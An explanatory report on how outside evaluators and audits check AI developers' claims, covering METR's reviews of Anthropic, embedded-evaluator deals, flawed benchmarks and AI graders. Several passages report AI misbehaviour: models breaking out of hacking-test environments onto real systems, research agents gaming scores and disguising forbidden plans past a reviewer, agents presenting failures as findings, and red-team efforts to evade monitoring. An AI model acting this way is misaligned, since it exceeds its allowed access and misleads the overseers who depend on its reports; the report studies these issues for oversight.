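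METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't cause the current speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, but this estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff disagree about the figure. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these polls very little weight. Someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the result.

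METR did its own calculation to check whether Anthropic's scores imply a speed-up, but it took most of the scores on trust. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not rerun the benchmarks on them. Including these models made METR's figure higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic had already reported in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, between July and October.

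Anthropic had reasons to prefer either a low or a high figure, so it is hard to guess which way it would have shaded the data, if at all. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, which made a doubling of speed at his own company awkward. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might be pleased to hear that its products were improving twice as fast.

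### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

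METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than 2" is accurate, but most people would take it to mean a lower number, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

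This is a good argument for letting an outsider read both the public and private reports. Someone with only the public report could have checked all of it for consistency and found nothing wrong. The private report also contained a reason to think the estimate was too high, so Anthropic may have believed its public wording was fair. Even so, the public report left out the doubt about whether the company had reached a number that readers would care about.

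METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' work, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

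METR published this review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered, and Anthropic had trained newer models in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. A finding that the July models posed little risk is still useful in November, but mainly to someone who also knows how capable the newer models are.

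### The evidence behind the black bars

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions difficult even to describe without revealing what they covered.

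METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers who can't see this evidence therefore have to trust METR's judgement in weighing it, as well as its honesty and accuracy in reporting it. Other competent people might have weighed it differently. METR says that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

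Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions more fully in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster and worsen the risks METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

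McCandlish's argument is persuasive for redacting descriptions of training methods that a rival could copy. It is weaker for redacting evidence about how fast progress is or whether it will soon run into limits, since that would teach a rival less about how to go faster. KSL reports that the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material described methods and how much was evidence about progress. They also can't separate Anthropic's commercial reason from its safety reason, because either would lead it to make the same redactions.

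*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written six weeks earlier and in a personal capacity, argues more generally against relying on evaluators' private judgement. Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because the science of how people might lose control of AI is so young. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its operators. If only a few evaluators see the evidence, other researchers can't argue about what it means, and the field can't work out what its standards should be.

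An accountant's opinion can be useful even when the company's books stay private, because accountants largely agree on how to read them. But METR's staff could not fully agree among themselves. Their disagreement supports Cotra's view, at least for questions like this one, though it doesn't resolve McCandlish's worry about rivals.

More people could see the full evidence without it becoming public. Brundage and colleagues suggest that company boards, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full METR report from Anthropic. A second evaluator could also read the same evidence without knowing METR's conclusion. If it reached a similar figure, the public would know that the estimate didn't depend on one team's judgement, and rivals would learn nothing new.

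### A desk and a laptop

McCandlish says the November assessment began well before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and is separate from it. Anthropic described the programme on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says the aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out three tiers:

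- In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these in public.
- In the third, they have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as in the second tier.

SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Accenture's arrangement was also at an early stage in October, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

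METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six researchers have Anthropic computers and office space, and can see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams can. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This could matter as much as the computers, because employees may mention problems, such as a test that went badly, that an evaluator wouldn't know to request documents about.

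Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings but can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, without revealing the redacted content.

As written, these terms are much better than those of the November assessment, when Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. Evidence about how quickly training is becoming more efficient, for instance, doesn't clearly fall into any of the three categories CNA lists. But in its shorter report of the announcement, CNA says the redactions cover areas "such as" these, so the list may be incomplete. The first report METR publishes under the new terms will show how narrow the categories are in practice.

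Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Like those examiners, METR has a desk inside the company and access to records. But Anthropic chose METR and presumably could end the arrangement, while a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

With this access, METR could reach AAL-2 at Anthropic. It would see much more than one model and could check many of the company's statements against internal records, but it would still have to assume that the systems it can reach contain the records that matter. METR would also need more than six people to cover everything AAL-3 requires.

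### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI will let the evaluators use model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of several of the agreements.

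Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not encourage models to work secretly against the company.
2. Models do not do so even in tests designed to provoke it.
3. Models have not tried to do so while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model were reasoning about doing so, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

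The second claim is the easiest for Apollo to check because Apollo can run its own tests. The third is harder to check because it is a claim that something is absent.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

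The agreement sets a different rule for what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company against gossip and misunderstandings, but an engineer who is the only witness to something may have no way to get it into the report unless OpenAI confirms it. After the October firings, some employees may decide not to speak to Apollo.

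METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, and it will see samples of the model's work and the records of OpenAI's monitoring. The first phase will focus on this run, so METR may not be able to follow a problem into other runs. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring.

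Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will use its tools to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment. The work may make the models safer, but it will be less useful to people who want to know whether OpenAI's claims are true.

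Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four assessors good choices, but he complains that OpenAI promised more. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access, but the published terms don't give anyone that access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers and others also objected to the restrictions. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still deliver what Altman promised.

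### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI entered these arrangements voluntarily. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't make developers hire an outside auditor. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it.

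California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that used none can comply by disclosing that. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Some laws require audits of narrower subjects. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor could complete either audit without learning whether a model can break into a computer network.

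## What errors have direct checks of AI claims found?

METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had misdescribed the result of a staff survey it relied on. METR learned this after Anthropic shared the survey questions and answered follow-ups, though no law required Anthropic to show METR the survey.

### Sixteen answers

Claude Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer show its limits. The company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees to argue that the model was not about to automate AI research. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic said none of the 16 thought it could.

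METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that five of the 16 employees had at first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic messaged these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never answered the actual question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. The actual count was eleven employees who put the chance below 50% at first, four who did so after the messages, and one who gave no direct answer.

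METR had a more serious objection to the answer choices. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Questioning only the people who gave worrying answers can also bias a survey. Suppose four of 16 employees think a model is ready, and a quarter of each group ticks the wrong box. Three of the four say it is ready, and so do three of the other twelve. If the company questions only those six, the three who ticked the wrong box correct themselves, and the final count is three. The true count is four, but nobody questions the employee who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, but it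 had only summaries of the conversations. It knew about the missing answer because Anthropic mentioned it in correspondence.

METR still accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests and the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. The lack of such reports is stronger evidence than it would usually be, because a model that could do the work of a whole field would be hard to overlook. But Anthropic didn't have those months of experience when it published its report in February.

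METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had left out of its argument. This omission looked more important by November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic was expected to correct the survey result, so METR wrote a second version of its review without its objection to that result. METR recommends the original to readers. Anthropic had the right to veto both versions but let METR publish them without redactions.

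### The function nobody mentioned

A mistake in a benchmark affects everyone who quotes a score from it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. After OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, developers routinely quoted scores on it when they launched models. OpenAI also used it to forecast how soon models might be able to do dangerous work on their own.

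The word "Verified" refers to an earlier direct check. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that OpenAI was worried about underestimating or overestimating what models could do. The company had software engineers examine 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, with three people reviewing each, and kept 500.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a second check. The company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

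Most of these faults could make a correct solution fail. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description, so a model could repair the program and still fail because it had given the function a different name. In another, the description covered one bug and the tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified, so the figure doesn't mean that most of the benchmark is broken. But if all 82 were impossible, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%, not far above the best published score of 80.9%. Progress had slowed in the previous six months, possibly because few solvable problems remained.

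OpenAI also found a fault that makes scores too high. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see whether they already knew the problems. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or descriptions, so they had probably seen them in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a few points.

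OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It had checked Pro for leaked answers, but apparently had not yet audited how Pro marks solutions. The next day, someone who had audited the whole benchmark reported in a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and that the benchmark's maintainers had not answered a message.

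OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reached a similar conclusion about Pro. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. OpenAI's AI-assisted review judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

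Scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have passed many of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, and in other cases a model may have guessed the missing requirement or memorized the answer.

### An answer key with mistakes in it

Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in a much larger share of its questions. It launched in November 2024 with help from more than 60 mathematicians (Miller, 2026, *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*). AI companies and journalists used it for about 19 months to measure how close models were to doing research mathematics.

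A second mathematician had reviewed each problem before Epoch AI used it. The reference site systems-analysis.ru describes an early follow-up review of 35 problems that found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions. If those were eight different problems, 23% of the sample was faulty. But a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 40%, so the result should have prompted a larger check.

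In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people reviewed them, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, but the errors would have affected any company's models.

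Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly the same. The original scores were therefore probably still a good guide to which model was best at mathematics, but they understated how close AI was to research mathematics. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%.

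### Four announcements about one open connection

The internet incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during hacking tests in an environment run by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic had wrongly believed that the environment was closed.

Anthropic checked its test records only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's own models had broken out of a different test environment and into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reading the records on 23 July and had identified all three of its incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Between then and July, Anthropic, Irregular and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had all failed to notice the open connection.

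OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents in early August. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during tests in May. Irregular then said that all four companies' cases came from the same issue, as Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports. Four of the largest AI developers had relied on the same supplier. It has about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

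Irregular was responsible for isolating the environment, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, has accepted that it failed to. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, he said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and Irregular fixed the problem the same day. It is less clear who was supposed to confirm that the controls worked. OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. Meta learned about its case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, so its own monitoring apparently hadn't caught it.

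In July, Anthropic wrote that both companies could have prevented the incidents, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the cause more briefly, as a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who reads only the second might not realise that Anthropic could have checked the connection too.

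Neumann and Singh write in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that several organisations contribute parts of an AI system, and each can usually see only the parts it manages. Irregular managed the network and Anthropic wrote the prompt, so each could have found no fault in its own part even though the two parts contradicted each other. Finding the contradiction required checking both parts together.

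Constantin argues that the incidents suggest the four companies didn't supervise their shared supplier well enough, because all of the incidents involved one badly configured environment. If each company had lost control of its models separately, that would suggest something about the models. The argument is right about how the models got online, but it doesn't cover what they did there, and the models differed. One of Anthropic's older models kept going after recognising that it had probably reached a real company's system, while a newer one stopped.

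The discovery probably had little effect on the models' test scores, because it involved only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. But it disproved the assumption that a hacking test could not harm anyone outside the test. Not every such incident came from the same mistake. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown weakness, and in an incident the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

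There may be more cases. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had been affected. Google's case became public six weeks later, although Irregular says it had told the developers concerned in late July. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality. It published its own account on 14 August, but Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) notes that this account didn't give the total number of incidents.

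### Second place or thirty-second?

An identity check establishes whether the model that was tested is the one people can use. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The score put Maverick in second place, and journalists and users took it as a measure of the model that people could download.

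Meta had submitted a different version from the one anyone could download. Its announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but many readers missed this or didn't realise how much it mattered. Researchers who tried both versions noticed the one on LMArena wrote longer answers and used many more emojis. Within days, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

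In this case the conclusion did change, within about a week. Outsiders could compare the two versions because Meta had published the weights of one and LMArena was running the other. If Meta had kept both to itself, outsiders might have had only the small print to rely on.

Meta denied training its models on test questions and said it regularly experiments with customised versions. Shivalika Singh and colleagues later reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of their analysis. Testing many versions can raise a company's best score even if the versions are all equally good. If random variation in scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average.

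The same question comes up whenever someone pays for access to a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use a model running on another company's computers. The company might run a compressed version to save money or change the model without announcing it. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), using models whose weights Meta had published:

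1. They sent the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model that they ran themselves.
2. They collected several answers to each prompt from both, because a model's answers vary.
3. They measured whether answers from the same source resembled each other more than they resembled answers from the other source.
4. They calculated how often a difference that large would arise by chance if both sources were running the same model.

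In a test of 31 API services, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the reference copy of the model. Compression or different software settings could also cause a mismatch, so this doesn't prove that the 11 companies were cheating. The other 20 services passed, which supports the companies' claims about which model they were running, but the test can miss changes. In trials with deliberately altered models, it typically detected the alteration about 77% of the time with ten answers per prompt.

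A company could also make cheating harder to detect. Will Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that tests based only on a model's answers struggle to detect compression or occasional substitution. If a company uses a cheaper model for one request in ten, a tester who collects 100 answers gets about ten from the cheaper model and the rest from the expected one. Most leading developers keep their weights secret, so outsiders have no reference copy to compare with. Cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve are meant to solve this problem.

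### The problems nobody rechecked

In all these cases, people relied on a claim that someone with the right access could have checked. Most of the checks only required someone to count the direct answers to one question, try to reach an outside website, or read a problem alongside its hidden tests. FrontierMath was the exception, because checking a proof at that level takes a good mathematician a long time. Some of the errors had lasted more than a year even though thousands of people knew the scores or used the benchmarks.

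The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

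These cases don't show how common such errors are, because people mostly looked where they already expected trouble. OpenAI reviewed the problems its model kept failing, and Anthropic searched its records after another company's models had escaped. METR's *Updates* lists two attempts, each lasting three weeks, to get around companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Both found new weaknesses, but the people involved were looking for them. Checks with mostly favourable results, such as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), get less attention.

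If two people search for errors separately, comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faulty problems and another finds 24, with 16 on both lists. The second reviewer found 16 of the first one's 20, or 80%. If she found 80% of all the faulty problems, her 24 imply a total of about 30. The two lists contain 28 different problems, so about two faulty problems probably remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same kind of fault.

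OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro can't provide such an estimate for the whole benchmark. Both covered only the 286 tasks that its filter had flagged, so neither could find a fault in the other 445. The audit of SWE-bench Verified also left out 362 problems because o3 solved them consistently, but a model can also pass a problem consistently when the tests are too lenient. Reviewing a random sample of those 362 would show how common that is, and the result would be worth publishing even if the reviewers found nothing wrong.

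## Can AI systems do the checking?

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified left out 362 problems. Engineers would need weeks to review them, but an AI model could probably read them all in an afternoon. Developers already use models for such work, with mixed results. On SWE-bench Pro, for instance, OpenAI's AI-assisted review found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

Suppose the developer in the minister's example has an AI model read the forty transcripts, and the model reports three successful break-ins. Anyone who accepts that figure is deferring to the model. Whether they should depends partly on what kind of thing the report is.

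### A gauge, a witness or neither

An AI reader's report resembles an instrument reading because a machine produced it, but it also resembles testimony because it comes in sentences and the machine can answer questions about it. People rely on a soot meter because engineers understand how it works and have tested it on air with a known amount of soot. Engineers can similarly test an AI reader on transcripts they have already marked. But nobody can yet explain in detail how a large model reaches a verdict, so when an AI reader does well on the test, it is hard to know which other transcripts it will judge well.

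Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists' grounds for relying on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, are philosophically new and can't be reduced to their grounds for relying on instruments or experts. If he is right, neither a good calibration record nor a fluent explanation is enough by itself.

In theories such as Hardwig's, scientists can safely depend on one another because they trust people who take responsibility for their work, and institutions help to control that trust. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that these theories leave a gap, because an AI system can't take responsibility. Scientists can only rely on it, and they do so blindly because they can't see how it works. This suggests that a person should take responsibility for the AI's count of break-ins,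 after checking some of its verdicts herself. Otherwise she would be relying on the model blindly too.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller have proposed a middle category called quasi-testimony. A device can't testify as a person does, but people may treat its output much like testimony if it meets standards modelled on those for human speakers. Anyone doing this would need to remember that machines make different mistakes from people, and that a small change in input can cause a large error. Freiman has since suggested treating beliefs based on technology as a category of their own.

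Duran defends relying on algorithms nobody can see into, as long as they are reliable. He tries to answer the objection that such algorithms can make errors too rare to affect their measured accuracy but serious when they happen. Such errors matter a lot in safety work. An AI reader could mark 99.9% of 10,000 transcripts correctly and still be worthless as a check, if the ten it got wrong were the only ten in which the model stole a password. A developer who wants to rely on an AI reader should therefore test it on transcripts with planted thefts.

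### Claude's marks for Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

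Anthropic produced these figures by having its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Neither Mint nor Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions this, so their readers wouldn't know that Claude had in effect rated its own contribution.

If Claude mislabelled a tenth of the tasks in each direction, the true share would be 20% rather than the measured 26%. But that error rate would have produced a February figure of at least 10%, and the actual figure was lower. So if Anthropic used the same method for both months, Claude can't have wrongly credited itself with many tasks in February. It may do so more often now, because more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and there may be many more tasks near the border between AL3, where a person directs the AI closely, and AL4.

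People could test this by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic did a similar check in a study of its programming tool, Claude Code, in which a model sorted work sessions by type. Automatic logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. Logs can't show who had the idea for an experiment, though, so the research index needs human raters. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks others could reproduce the index with third-party validation.

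Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its AI agents, about 30,000 of which are at work at any one time. Mint reports that one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them reach a person. Staff therefore depend on AI to judge the rest. If they read a random 300 of those and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were serious, which would still allow for nearly 1,000 serious cases a week.

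### Graders that make the same mistakes

An AI grader is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Both studies used models that are now old, so the figures for current ones may differ.

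Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of its answers and a grader catches 80% of these, so errors remain in 2% of the answers. If half of the errors come from a blind spot the grader shares, and it catches none of those but still catches 80% of the rest, errors remain in 6%. Adding a second copy of the grader would only reduce this to 5.2%, even if the copies' other misses were independent of each other.

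### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

Automated research is easiest to check when a fixed score decides whether it worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five AI agents to train small models out of bad habits. There were ten of these, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents all ran Claude Opus 4.8. A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks, working out how much of the gap to a perfect score it had closed:

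closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had also proposed methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

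The team used the operating system to keep the hidden benchmark out of the agents' reach, so it didn't have to trust them not to look. It also made each agent describe its method in writing before seeing any result. These precautions seem wise, because the team found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score. In eight, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it.

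That reviewer and the model that later confirmed the suspected cases of cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8. A trick that looked legitimate to the researcher might look legitimate to its reviewer, so 39 is probably best read as a minimum. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. An AI system can apparently do much of this work on a stronger one. But people had chosen the ten failures, and neither the agents nor the audit looked for any others.

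### Two rejected papers

Much research has no score to maximise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8, and graphics chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' paper as a conference reviewer would.

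The agents did all the engineering, including debugging faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for AI access unspent.

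The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Over about fifteen rounds, their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. This is only weak evidence that AI can recognise good research before it can produce any, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't establish how accurate the AI reviews were. They could find out more by giving the same reviewers the two original papers, mixed in with the agents' drafts.

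The reviews didn't help the agents much. Serious objections appeared alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A more lenient outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited the recommendation in their final reports.

Two papers are a very small sample, though a repeat of one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review isn't a very reliable standard either. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter.

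### A proof nobody has to read

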